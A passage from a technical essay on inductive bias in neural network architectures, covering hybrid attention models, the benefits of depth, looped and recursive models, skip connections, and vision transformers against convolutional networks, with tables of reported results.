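Gains in quality are harder to establish. Grazzi and colleagues reproduce results for four models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. GLA is a form of linear attention with a diagonal update matrix. The last three columns are tests that require finding information in a given text:

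| Model | Average of six general benchmarks | SWDE | FDA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.9 | 66.6 | 27.4 | 31.5 |
| Mamba | 50.0 | 41.4 | 6.2 | 35.2 |
| GLA | 51.0 | 50.6 | 19.9 | 42.6 |
| DeltaNet | 51.6 | 49.5 | 17.2 | 37.4 |

Models without any ordinary attention matched the transformer on general benchmarks. They fell well behind on SWDE and FDA but did better on SQuAD, so a fixed state does not harm every kind of retrieval. Text length may be part of the reason. When Jelassi and colleagues compared larger models on SQuAD, Mamba kept up with a transformer on short paragraphs but fell behind on longer ones.

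Hybrid models keep some attention layers to prevent such losses. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), which converts existing transformers into hybrids, describes a trade-off in which more attention layers preserve retrieval and exact matching but use more computation and memory. The choice of layers also matters, because replacing a critical one can degrade the model. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) formulates the problem as choosing a fixed number of layers to keep. There are 134,596 ways to keep six of 24 layers, so a ratio such as three replaced layers to one kept describes only part of a design. The aim of these conversions is to keep most of the original transformer's quality with less computation and memory.

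Linear layers may do more than store information efficiently. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), ordinary attention retrieves information in hybrid language models, but linear attention helps build the query that determines what is retrieved. This division makes sense given the copying procedure, where assembling the last few symbols takes little memory but searching for them takes a lot.

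A recurrent layer could most plausibly make a hybrid better than a pure transformer at state tracking, but only some recurrent layers would help. Mamba-2 has diagonal update matrices, so under the assumptions of Merrill and colleagues it stays within TC⁰. Attention and any fixed stack of the two also stay within TC⁰, so such a hybrid still cannot track five objects at every length in a single pass. DeltaNet layers with the wider range could help more. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet language models with that range, and these predicted code and mathematical text better than the originals did, and general text about as well.

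## Depth and skip connections

Networks usually stack convolutional, recurrent or attention layers, so that each layer works on the output of the one before. A network with $n$ layers computes $f_n(\dots f_2(f_1(x)))$, so depth assumes that the target function is a composition of simpler steps. Using the same weights in every layer adds the assumption that the same step repeats. A *skip connection* adds a layer's input to its output, which amounts to assuming that each step changes its input only modestly.

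### What composition makes cheap

The standard example is the *tent map*. For inputs between 0 and 1 it is

$$m(x) = 2\,\sigma(x) - 4\,\sigma(x - \tfrac12), \qquad \sigma(z) = \max(0, z),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 at $x = \tfrac12$ and falls back to 0. It takes two hidden units. Because $x$ and $1-x$ have the same output, the map folds the interval in half, and whatever the next layer does to the left half also happens to the right half in mirror image. Applying the map twice gives two peaks and four straight pieces. The inputs 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, for instance, all end at 0.4. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so ten of them produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ pieces from 20 hidden units, two in each of ten layers.

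A network with one hidden layer outputs a weighted sum of its units, and each unit $\sigma(wx+b)$ bends at a single point. A function with 1,024 pieces has 1,023 bends, so one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) proves more generally that adding functions with $p$ and $q$ pieces gives at most $p+q$ pieces, while composing them can give $pq$.

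The shallow network can't closely approximate the folded function either. The function's troughs and peaks give 1,024 evenly spaced points with alternating labels. Telgarsky shows that a function with $t$ pieces misclassifies at least a fraction $(n-4t)/(3n)$ of $n$ such points. With 100 units in one hidden layer, $t$ is at most 101, so the shallow network gets at least 20% of the points wrong, while the 20-unit deep network classifies them all correctly.

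A more general theorem in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) compares networks of any two sufficiently different depths. For example, a network with 16,008 layers and 24,012 units can compute a function that no network with at most 20 layers and about a million units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. Even one extra layer can matter when there are many inputs. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) describes a function that a small three-layer network can represent, but a two-layer network needs a width exponential in the number of inputs to approximate it well.

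These results apply only to complicated functions with a particular kind of regularity. The ten-layer network has only 61 weights, counting biases, whereas an arbitrary function with 1,024 pieces takes more than a thousand numbers to describe. The network can therefore only produce functions whose many pieces follow from a few rules, and choosing depth at a fixed size assumes that the function to be learned is of this kind. Telgarsky shows a similar limit with random labels. Once the number of points is somewhat larger than the number of weights times the square of the depth, no setting of the weights gets more than three quarters of the points right, for nearly all labellings.

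The tent map construction is also fragile. If its slopes were 1 and −1 instead of 2 and −2, the peak would reach only ½. Every later fold would receive inputs only on its left half, so ten folds would still give just two pieces. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) notes that even slight changes to the weights behind such repeated maps can change their behaviour. As Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the theorem does not establish whether practical tasks have this structure or whether training would find the compact solution.

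### Learning a hierarchy from examples

Depth could also reduce the number of training examples needed, if training does exploit a compositional structure. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, tested this with an artificial task called the *random hierarchy model*, which generates inputs from their labels. Each label can be represented by any of $m$ sequences of $s$ high-level features. Each of these features can in turn be represented by any of $m$ sequences of $s$ lower-level features, and so on for $L$ levels. The network receives only the bottom level, which is $d = s^L$ features long, and has to recover the label. Each task has its own randomly chosen sequences, and no two features share a sequence.

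In a small case with $L = s = m = 2$, label 1 becomes PQ or QP, and label 0 becomes PP or QQ. P then becomes 00 or 11, and Q becomes 01 or 10. Label 1 therefore produces the eight four-bit strings with an odd number of ones. A learner that discovers that 00 and 11 are synonyms, and likewise 01 and 10, can replace each pair with one symbol. This halves the length of the input, and repeating the step gives the label.

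With $n_c$ labels, the model can generate $n_c\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$ different inputs. Fully connected networks with two layers learned the task only from a substantial fixed share of all of them. Networks with more than $L$ layers needed about $n_c\, m^L$ examples. With $s = 2$ and $n_c = m = 8$, this comes to:

| Levels | Input length | Possible inputs | Examples for a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
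| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | about 280 trillion | 32,768 |

If anything, the comparison favors the shallow networks, because they only needed an error below 70% of chance level, while the deep networks needed one below 10% of chance level. However, the shallow results are for two-level tasks, so the claim about taller hierarchies is an extrapolation.

Most of the experiments used convolutional networks whose windows matched the hierarchy, but fully connected networks with more than $L$ layers behaved similarly, so much of the result was due to depth rather than to the matched windows. Cagnetta and colleagues also measured how much the second layer's output changed when they swapped synonyms in the input. This sensitivity dropped at the same training set size as the test error, as expected if the network solves the task by merging synonyms.

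A network can identify synonyms because they have the same statistical relation to the label. About $n_c\, m^L$ examples are enough for these relations to stand out from sampling noise. This depends on the rules being random, which usually makes some low-level features more common under one label than another. The four-bit example is an exception because the pair 00 is equally common under both labels, which leaves no correlations from which to learn its hierarchy. The advantage of depth also disappeared in networks trained in a "lazy" regime, where the internal features hardly change, even though the architecture matched the task.

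### When only a deep network will do

In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) argue that training may fail on the tasks where depth has the greatest theoretical advantage. They study fractals such as the Cantor set, which is built by starting with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly removing the middle third of every remaining piece. After $n$ levels, points in the remaining $2^n$ pieces are labeled +1, and points in the gaps are labeled −1. A deep network can represent this function efficiently by folding the pieces on top of each other, much as in the tent map.

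A shallow network's accuracy depends on where the negative examples lie. If many of them are in the large gaps from the first few levels, it can classify those correctly, even if it misses the rest. If all of them are in the smallest gaps, it does hardly better than chance.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that gradient descent fails in the second case, even on a deep network. After $j$ levels, the remaining pieces have total length $(2/3)^j$, which is 0.03% for $j = 20$. A randomly initialised network has relatively few bends, so it is very unlikely that any fall inside these pieces. The network is then linear on each piece, but positive and negative examples alternate within each piece on a much finer scale, so their contributions to the gradient cancel.

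A network with 101 layers and 100 units per layer can represent the 50-level version exactly. But Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's bound implies that, with at least 99% probability over the initial weights, the exact gradient is zero and the error is 50%. Gradients from a finite sample are not exactly zero, but the loss is so flat that they consider training highly unlikely to succeed.

They conjecture that, in general, gradient descent cannot train a deep network on a task if shallow networks can do no better than chance on it. They prove this only for Cantor distributions, with a particular initialisation and loss. The example is also extreme, since gaps at the 50th level are about $10^{-24}$ wide, too small for any real measurement. In their experiments on a two-dimensional Cantor set with five levels and 50,000 training examples, deeper networks did better when the negative examples were spread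 evenly over the levels, and a wide enough five-layer network reached almost zero error. Accuracy fell drastically when the negative examples were concentrated at the finest levels. On one other fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, concentrating them there made no difference to wide networks.

The random hierarchy model is compatible with the conjecture. Its low-level features correlate with the label, so a crude classifier could beat chance, which gives a deep network something to improve on. I would guess that most tasks where depth helps in practice also have a rough solution that a shallow network can compute, and need depth to refine it.

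### Repeating the same layers

The ten folds of the tent map are identical, so a network that applies one pair of units ten times can compute the function with a tenth of the units. The number of weights stays constant however many folds the target has. Sharing weights across layers is a hard bias because it excludes every function whose steps have to differ, just as weight sharing in a convolutional layer excludes functions that treat positions differently.

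In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) tested *looped transformers*, which pass their input through the same block of layers several times. On one task, adding 32 three-digit numbers without writing down intermediate results, a 12-layer transformer got every answer right and a one-layer transformer got none right. One layer looped 12 times reached 99.6% with a twelfth of the 12-layer model's weights. On artificial maths problems with chains of dependent quantities, one layer looped eight times scored 73.2%, matching an eight-layer model, while a single pass through one layer scored 24.5%. These tasks evidently need many steps of computation, but the same layer can perform each step.

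Ordinary text also requires knowledge, which takes up weights. The researchers trained language models on 250 billion tokens, using a 24-layer model with a billion weights as the baseline. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other columns are average scores in percent:

| Model | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Questions about a given text | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
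|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, looped 6 times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The "reasoning primitives" are small puzzles such as finding $d$ from $a=1$, $b=2$, $c=a$, $d=b$. On these, a model with four looped layers beats the full model, which has six times as many layers, although the looped model predicts text worse and recalls far fewer facts. Saunshi and colleagues say it is still an open question why looping shifts what a model is good at.

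A soft version of the same bias largely avoids this drawback. The researchers kept all 24 layers separate but added a term to the loss that rewards similar weights in successive blocks. With blocks of four layers and a strong enough reward, perplexity was 7.38, about the same as the baseline's, while scores rose from 29.3% to 36.4% on maths word problems and from 47.5% to 57.2% on reasoning primitives. This supports Wilson's case for soft biases over hard ones, at least when a model has to store facts as well as repeat steps.

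Where training data are very scarce, tying the layers together completely can pay off. The *Tiny Recursive Model* of Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, has two layers and between 5 and 19 million weights, depending on the task. It keeps a current answer $y$ and a scratchpad $z$, and works on a question $x$ as follows:

1. The network updates $z$ six times, using $x$, $y$ and $z$.
2. The same network updates $y$ once, using $y$ and $z$.
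3. It repeats both steps three times, which amounts to 42 layers of computation.
4. It starts again from the improved $y$ and $z$, up to 16 times. During training, each of these rounds has its own loss.

On very hard Sudoku puzzles, with 1,000 puzzles for training and 423,000 for testing, the model solved 87.4%. Changing one part of the design at a time gave:

| Version | Weights | Puzzles solved |
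|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5 million | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for $y$ and $z$ | 10 million | 82.4% |
| Four layers with fewer repetitions | 10 million | 79.5% |
| Attention instead of a fully connected layer across the grid | 7 million | 74.7% |
| 12 layers of computation per round instead of 42 | 5 million | 73.7% |
| Gradient through only the last update of $z$ and of $y$ | 5 million | 56.5% |

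The second and third rows are the most direct evidence for weight sharing, because adding weights while keeping computational depth similar made the model worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that sharing prevents overfitting but has no theory to support this. The fourth row shows that the effect of removing attention depends on the task. The model without attention does better on Sudoku's small fixed grid, but in another test it solves none of the 30 × 30 mazes, compared with 85.3% for the version with attention.

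Repetition within a round may matter less than repetition across rounds. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the Tiny Recursive Model's larger predecessor, on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, each with a few solved examples. Training with several rounds instead of one raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the recursion inside each round added only about three points. Since every round uses the same weights, this is still evidence for repeating a step, but it also shows that the benefit depends heavily on how the loop is trained.

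The Tiny Recursive Model scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model of the time, scored 37.0% and 4.9%. Some large models already scored higher, such as xAI's Grok 4 with 66.7% and 16.0%, and newer ones have since scored far higher than the Tiny Recursive Model. The paper on the model won first place among the papers in the competition that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes. Its scores are still notable for a network with 7 million weights, though it had the help of about 1,000 altered copies of each training puzzle.

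### The degradation experiment

A skip connection changes a block of layers from $y = F(x)$ to

$$y = x + F(x).$$

If the weights in $F$ are zero, the block passes its input $x$ on unchanged. With small initial weights, the block changes $x$ only slightly, and it has to learn only the difference between the desired output and $x$, called the *residual*. This is a soft bias, because $F$ can still learn to cancel $x$ and replace it.

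The case for skip connections comes from an experiment by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained ordinary "plain" convolutional networks of different depths and found that adding layers beyond a certain point made the results worse. On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer plain network had a higher error than a 20-layer one, even on the training images, which rules out overfitting as the cause.

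The deeper network's higher training error can't come from a lack of suitable functions either. If its extra layers passed their input on unchanged and its other layers were copied from the shallower network, the two networks would have the same training error. Training doesn't find this solution or any other that is as good.

Adding a skip connection around every two layers reversed the effect. These are the error rates on ImageNet, a dataset with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes:

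| Layers | Plain | With skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The networks in each row have the same number of weights. At 18 layers, the skip connections sped up training but barely changed the final error, so the reduction in error is specific to deeper networks. With further changes to the design, the error fell to 21.43% at 152 layers. On CIFAR-10, a plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%, while the residual version reached 6.43%. A residual network with 1,202 layers also trained without difficulty, reaching a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, higher than that of the 110-layer residual network. He et al. attributed this to overfitting on a small dataset.

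"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" reports that the outputs of individual layers were generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, and smaller still in deeper residual networks. The trained networks thus behave roughly as the design assumes, with each layer making a modest change, and a smaller one when there are more layers.

### Why plain networks degrade

He and colleagues thought *vanishing gradients* were unlikely to explain why their deep plain networks trained poorly. As in a recurrent layer, gradients can shrink because they contain long products, here with one factor for each later layer. With a skip connection, each factor becomes $1 + F'(x)$, which stays near 1 as long as $F$ changes slowly. But their plain networks already used batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer to a standard spread, and the gradients they measured had a healthy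 size. Training three times as long didn't fix the problem. They suggested that deep plain networks might learn exponentially slowly, but left the reason open.

Gradients can be large and still be useless. The slope of the ten-fold tent map is 1,024 or −1,024 everywhere, but it changes sign 1,023 times between 0 and 1, so the slope at one input is almost no guide to the slope at an input one thousandth away. In 2017, Balduzzi and colleagues showed that something similar happens in plain networks with random weights, and called it the *shattered gradients* problem. The correlation between the gradients at different inputs roughly halves with every layer. In residual networks with batch normalisation, it falls only as one over the square root of the depth. At 50 layers, the correlation is about $10^{-15}$ in the plain network and 0.14 in the residual one.

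Balduzzi and colleagues supported this with an intervention. They chose initial weights that make a plain network compute a linear function at first, so its gradients are the same at every input. Very deep plain networks then trained well without skip connections. This is better evidence than a correlation between architecture and gradients, and it suggests that initialization matters more than the skip connections themselves.

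In 2018, Li and colleagues plotted how the loss of trained networks changed as they moved the weights in two random directions. For shallow networks, the surface looked like a smooth bowl. As plain networks got deeper, it became chaotic, with steep ridges and many dips, but it stayed bowl-shaped for deep networks with skip connections. The plots show only two directions out of hundreds of thousands or more, and only around the point where training ended. They also describe the difficulty of training deep plain networks more than they explain it, since a rough surface could itself be a consequence of shattered gradients.

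The three accounts are more compatible than they seem. Vanishing gradients stop training in deep networks without careful initialisation or normalisation. With those in place, the shattering account fits the remaining degradation best, because it explains why gradients of a normal size fail to help and because removing the shattering restored training. Skip connections reduce the degradation but do not always remove it. In the simplified networks of *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by 3.54 without skip connections and by 1.51 with them.

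### Deep layers that do little

The assumption of modest changes can be too strong. Most language models normalise the input to each block but not the running sum that the skip connections carry, so the sum grows with depth. If every block added an independent vector of length 1, the sum after 100 blocks would have a length of about 10, and the next block would change it by only a tenth. Sun and colleagues named this *the curse of depth* in 2025. They found that the deepest blocks of such models pass their input on almost unchanged, and that dividing the normalised inputs by the square root of the layer's number made these blocks more useful.

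In 2024, Gromov and colleagues deleted blocks of deep layers from several open language models and briefly retrained what was left. Scores on question-answering tests hardly changed until they had removed a large fraction of the layers, up to half in some models. Csordás, Manning and Potts reported in 2025 that layers in the second half of the models they studied contributed much less than those in the first half. They found no sign that the models used additional layers to combine more intermediate results on harder problems. Deeper models seemed to spread the same kind of computation over more layers, making finer adjustments at each one.

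This fits poorly with the idea that depth helps by composing steps. A network with skip connections can represent long compositions, but nothing forces it to use them, and the bias towards small changes makes that less likely. Looped models may do better on puzzles partly because their few layers have to be useful at every pass, although nobody seems to have tested that explanation directly.

### Wider residual paths

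*Hyper-connections*, which researchers at ByteDance introduced in 2024, loosen the assumption by replacing the single running sum with several parallel streams, usually four. If the rows of $X_l$ are the streams before layer $l$, the update is

$$X_{l+1} = A_l X_l + b_l\, F(a_l^\top X_l).$$

The weights $a_l$ combine the streams into one input for the layer, $b_l$ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and the matrix $A_l$ mixes information between them. With one stream and all three set to 1, this is the ordinary skip connection. The network can learn how strongly each layer should depend on earlier ones.

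With this added freedom, the signal can again grow exponentially with depth, because an input from the first layer reaches the last one through the product of all the matrices $A_l$. At the end of 2025, the company DeepSeek reported that in a model with 27 billion weights, the amplification peaked at a factor of around 3,000 and training became unstable.

DeepSeek's remedy, *manifold-constrained hyper-connections*, requires the entries of every $A_l$ to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the total over all streams stays the same. For two streams with the values 3 and 1,

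$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.8 \\ 1.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Products of such matrices have the same property, so the signal cannot blow up at any depth. In practice the constraint holds only approximately, and amplification peaked at about 1.6. The model scored 51.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, compared with 48.9% with unconstrained hyper-connections and 43.8% with ordinary skip connections. Training took 6.7% longer.

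The constraint preserves the average of the streams but not the differences between them. In the example, the difference shrinks from 2 to 1.6, and after 20 such layers only about 1% of it would remain. To keep the streams' information separate across many layers, the network has to learn matrices close to the identity, whereas an ordinary skip connection provides the identity from the start.

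## Underfitting, overfitting and how strong a bias should be

A strong bias lets a network learn from few examples if the bias's assumptions are roughly true, but limits its accuracy if they are false. The best strength therefore depends on both the task and the amount of data. In image recognition, transformers with few built-in assumptions outperformed standard convolutional networks when trained on hundreds of millions of images, though better convolutional networks later matched them. When data are scarce, as in robotics, convolution can still have a large advantage.

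### Three sources of test error

Let $R(f)$ be the error of a function $f$ over all possible inputs, and let $f^*$ be the target function. Let $f_H$ be the best function in the hypothesis space, $f_n$ the function in that space that best fits the $n$ training examples, and $\hat f$ the function that training actually returns. Then

$$R(\hat f) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f_H) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f_H)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

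In the three-bit example where the target copies the first bit, the best function that depends only on the number of ones gets two of the eight inputs wrong, so the approximation error is 25%. The function that fits the four training examples gets three wrong, because the only training example with two ones is the one such input whose first bit is 0. The extra 12.5% is estimation error. The optimisation error is zero because the learner found the best fit to the training examples.

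A stronger hard bias affects the three parts differently:

- **Approximation error** rises or stays the same, since removing functions cannot improve the best one left.
- **Estimation error** usually falls, because fewer wrong functions remain that could fit the training examples by chance.
- **Optimisation error** can move either way. Locality allowed gradient descent to find bit patterns that a fully connected network missed. But harder training may be part of the reason why built-in mirror symmetry hurt the robot controller.

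A soft bias leaves the approximation error unchanged, because it removes no functions from the hypothesis space. When many functions fit the training data perfectly, $f_n$ is not unique, so the boundary between estimation and optimisation error is partly a matter of convention. The optimisation error can be negative, because stopping early sometimes gives a lower test error than fitting the training data as closely as possible.

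Poor optimisation can cause high training error, as it did in He and colleagues' 56-layer plain network, so high training error alone doesn't show that a bias is too strong.

### When more data reverses the order

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a strongly biased learner has a test error of $0.05 + 100/n$ after $n$ examples, and a weakly biased one $0.01 + 10{,}000/n$. The constants represent approximation error, and the terms that shrink with $n$ represent estimation error. The two learners have equal test error when $0.04 = 9{,}900/n$, which gives $n = 247{,}500$.

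| Examples | Strong bias | Weak bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.0520 | 0.2100 |
| 247,500 | 0.0504 | 0.0504 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0501 | 0.0200 |

The strongly biased learner performs better below the crossover. More data hardly help it above that point, because it is already close to its limit of 0.05.

The crossover comes later if the assumption is more accurate. With a limit of 0.02 instead of 0.05, the strongly biased learner stays ahead up to 990,000 examples, and with a limit of 0.01 it stays ahead however many examples there are. With the limit at 0.05, data augmentation that cut the weakly biased learner's estimation error to a tenth would lower the crossover to 22,500 examples. A crossover in a real experiment therefore depends on the task and both complete training set-ups, not only on the architectures.

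Real errors also rarely fall as fast as $1/n$, and a bias can change how fast they fall, as seen in the scaling exponents of equivariant force fields.

### Vision transformers against convolutional networks

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, tested how far data can replace the assumptions of convolution. Their *vision transformer* cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and treats each patch like a word. From the first layer on, every patch can attend to every other. The network adds a learned position vector to each patch, but at the start of training these vectors contain no information about which patches are neighbours. Apart from cutting the image into patches and processing them all with the same weights, the design assumes almost nothing about images.

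The researchers trained the networks on one of three datasets (*pre-training*) and then continued training on ImageNet (*fine-tuning*). These are the resulting accuracies on ImageNet:

| Pre-training images | Transformer with 86 million weights | Transformer with 307 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.91% | 76.53% |
| 14 million | 83.97% | 85.15% |
| 303 million | 84.15% | 87.12% |

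With 1.3 million pre-training images, the transformers were less accurate than convolutional ResNets, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one. With 303 million, the order reversed. A large transformer reached 86.30% accuracy after about $7.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations of pre-training, while a large ResNet reached 85.56% after $1.1 \times 10^{21}$. Across five datasets, transformers needed a quarter to a half as much compute as ResNets for the same accuracy.

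Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained models on random subsets of the largest dataset, keeping the training settings fixed, to find how much data a transformer needs to overtake a ResNet. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million.

The trained transformers learned some of the missing structure from the data. Nearby patches had similar position vectors, and some attention heads in the early layers attended only to close neighbours. Putting convolutional layers in front of the transformer improved accuracy when compute was limited, but the benefit vanished in the largest models.

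Better training soon shifted the crossover. *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeiT, a vision transformer with carefully tuned training settings, reached 81.8% accuracy with 86 million weights and only ImageNet's 1.3 million images. The transformer of the same size in the table had reached 77.91% when trained on the same images, so part of the original gap came from the training settings.

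### Fully connected networks with enough data

A vision transformer still shares weights across patches. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) removed this sharing too by training fully connected networks, for which the order of the pixels is arbitrary. The networks had skip connections and normalisation, but no components specific to images.

Trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the best of them reached 75.4%, compared with 93.2% for ResNet-18, a convolutional network. The researchers then pre-trained similar networks on about 12 million images. For one network with 74 million weights, they report accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation, which here means flipping, cropping and blending images:

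| | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 58.1% | 75.4% |
| Pre-training on 12 million images | 69.9% | 91.5% |

A network trained without augmentation on 12 million extra images did worse than one trained only on augmented CIFAR-10 images, although the comparison is a little uneven because the augmented network in the top row also trained for 50 times as long. Augmentation supplies assumptions that the architecture lacks. Bachmann and colleagues found that networks trained with augmentation also learned more localised features.

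A network with twice as many blocks reached 94.2%, or 95.5% when it averaged its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image. This beats the ResNet, but the ResNet had no pre-training. A pre-trained ResNet in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' experiments reached 97.67% on CIFAR-10, with more data and larger images. On ImageNet, the best fully connected network reached 51.5% with pre-training and 100 crops, while ResNet-18 reached 69.7% from scratch. Objects in ImageNet are often off-centre, and the crops added 8 points there, so poor handling of position probably explains part of the gap.

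The weak bias also changes the best way to divide compute between weights and examples. For these networks, the best number of weights grew as $C^{0.35}$ with compute $C$, and the best number of examples as $C^{0.65}$. With 100 times as much compute, such a network should therefore have 5 times as many weights and train on 20 times as many examples. For transformers trained on text, the usual advice is about 10 times as many of each.

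"Scale can replace inductive bias" is a fair summary of the CIFAR-10 result if scale includes data augmentation. The networks did not perform well enough on ImageNet to support the claim there.

### A rematch at equal compute

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, objected that studies of vision transformers usually compared them with ResNets designed in 2015 and gave the transformers more compute. They pre-trained NFNets, a newer family of purely convolutional networks, on about 4 billion labelled images. The results on ImageNet were very close to those of the best transformers:

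| Network | Pre-training, in TPU-v4 core hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 (transformer) | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 (transformer) | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 (transformer) | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The NFNet reached 90.4% with an extra form of augmentation during fine-tuning. Its developers had optimised the design for this type of chip, and it runs less well on others. The transformers' accuracies come from other papers, which used 3 billion images, and Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' computing time. The comparison is too loose to rank the architectures, but a two- to fourfold advantage in compute, like the one Dosovitskiy and colleagues found, should still have been visible.

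The convolutional networks' loss kept falling as a power of compute across the whole range from 400 to 110,000 core hours, rather than levelling off as the crossover example would suggest. The approximation error of convolution on photographs must therefore be small. This is plausible because deep convolutional networks can combine information from the whole image and use the borders to work out absolute position. The ResNets' weaker results earlier probably had more to do with other features of their design than with locality and weight sharing.

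### Where the comparison stands

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 come mostly from fields with far less data than web photographs, such as robotics, where there may be only a few dozen demonstrations. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *X-Distill*, first trained small networks to reproduce the outputs of a large vision transformer on ImageNet, then trained them further to control simulated robots, with ten demonstrations per task. A convolutional network with 11 million weights succeeded 90.7% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a transformer of the same size. The convolutional network's bias may have helped in either stage, since the small transformer could already have been worse at reproducing the large transformer's outputs. A convolutional network with 89 million weights did slightly worse than the small one, at 86.6%.

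*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the exact ones, which removes the unavoidable part of the loss. Neither network had any pre-training:

| Training images | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.160 | 0.131 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.141 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.117 |
| 40,000 | 0.026 | 0.117 |

The convolutional network improved sixfold, while the transformer barely did. But the transformer was ahead at 100 images, so a stronger bias does not guarantee a lead on the smallest datasets. Perhaps neither network can learn to make more than rough guesses from so few images.

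Results on medical data are mixed. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) reports that ResNets trained on labelled heart recordings had the lowest loss on most datasets from outside the training distribution. Among models that learned without labels, transformers overtook ResNets only at very large model sizes, and adding data did not have the same effect. In *nnFoundation* (2026), a study of three-dimensional medical scans, larger transformers were substantially better than small ones, but larger convolutional networks gave no consistent benefit. The researchers released a small convolutional network and a large transformer because the first was better at local tasks and the second at global ones.

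Larger convolutional networks brought limited gains in radiology, in contrast to Smith and colleagues' results on photographs. The data, training objective and tasks all differ, so neither result shows how convolution scales in general. The evidence for small datasets is more consistent and favours convolution.

### Why the number of weights is a poor measure of bias

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how strongly it is biased. Zhang and colleagues trained networks that could fit random labels but still generalised well when trained on real ones. Classical measures of complexity depend on how many labellings a hypothesis space can fit, so they give no useful guarantee of generalisation for such networks.

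Wilson argues that an older kind of bound handles these cases. Assign each function $h$ a probability $P(h)$ before seeing any data. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples, every function satisfies

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

One choice is to give a function that compresses to $K$ bits a probability of about $2^{-K}$. With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a test error at most 8.3 percentage points above its training error. At 100,000 bits the margin is 83 points, which makes the bound nearly useless. The formula includes neither the number of weights nor the size of the hypothesis space. Wilson cites a bound of this family that guarantees an error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

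The bound applies to whatever function training returns, but it does not explain why training returns a compressible one. To find a compressible function, the learner needs a soft bias, such as a penalty on a polynomial's coefficients. In a textbook example, the penalty is the same for every coefficient, and a standard Bayesian criterion for choosing models prefers a polynomial of intermediate order. Wilson attributes this result, which seems to confirm that large models overfit, to the penalty. With a heavier penalty on higher powers, the same criterion can favour polynomials of arbitrarily high order.

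### Double descent

As a network grows, its test error can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called *double descent*. The error peaks near the size at which the network first becomes able to fit every training example, or *interpolate*. Belkin and colleagues made the pattern widely known in 2019, though Wilson traces it to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989.

This can happen in a tiny linear model. The target is 1, and each input feature is a noisy copy of it. The single training example has features 0.1, 1.2 and 0.9, and the test example has features 1.3, 0.8 and 1.1.

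- With no weights, the model predicts 0 and is off by 1.
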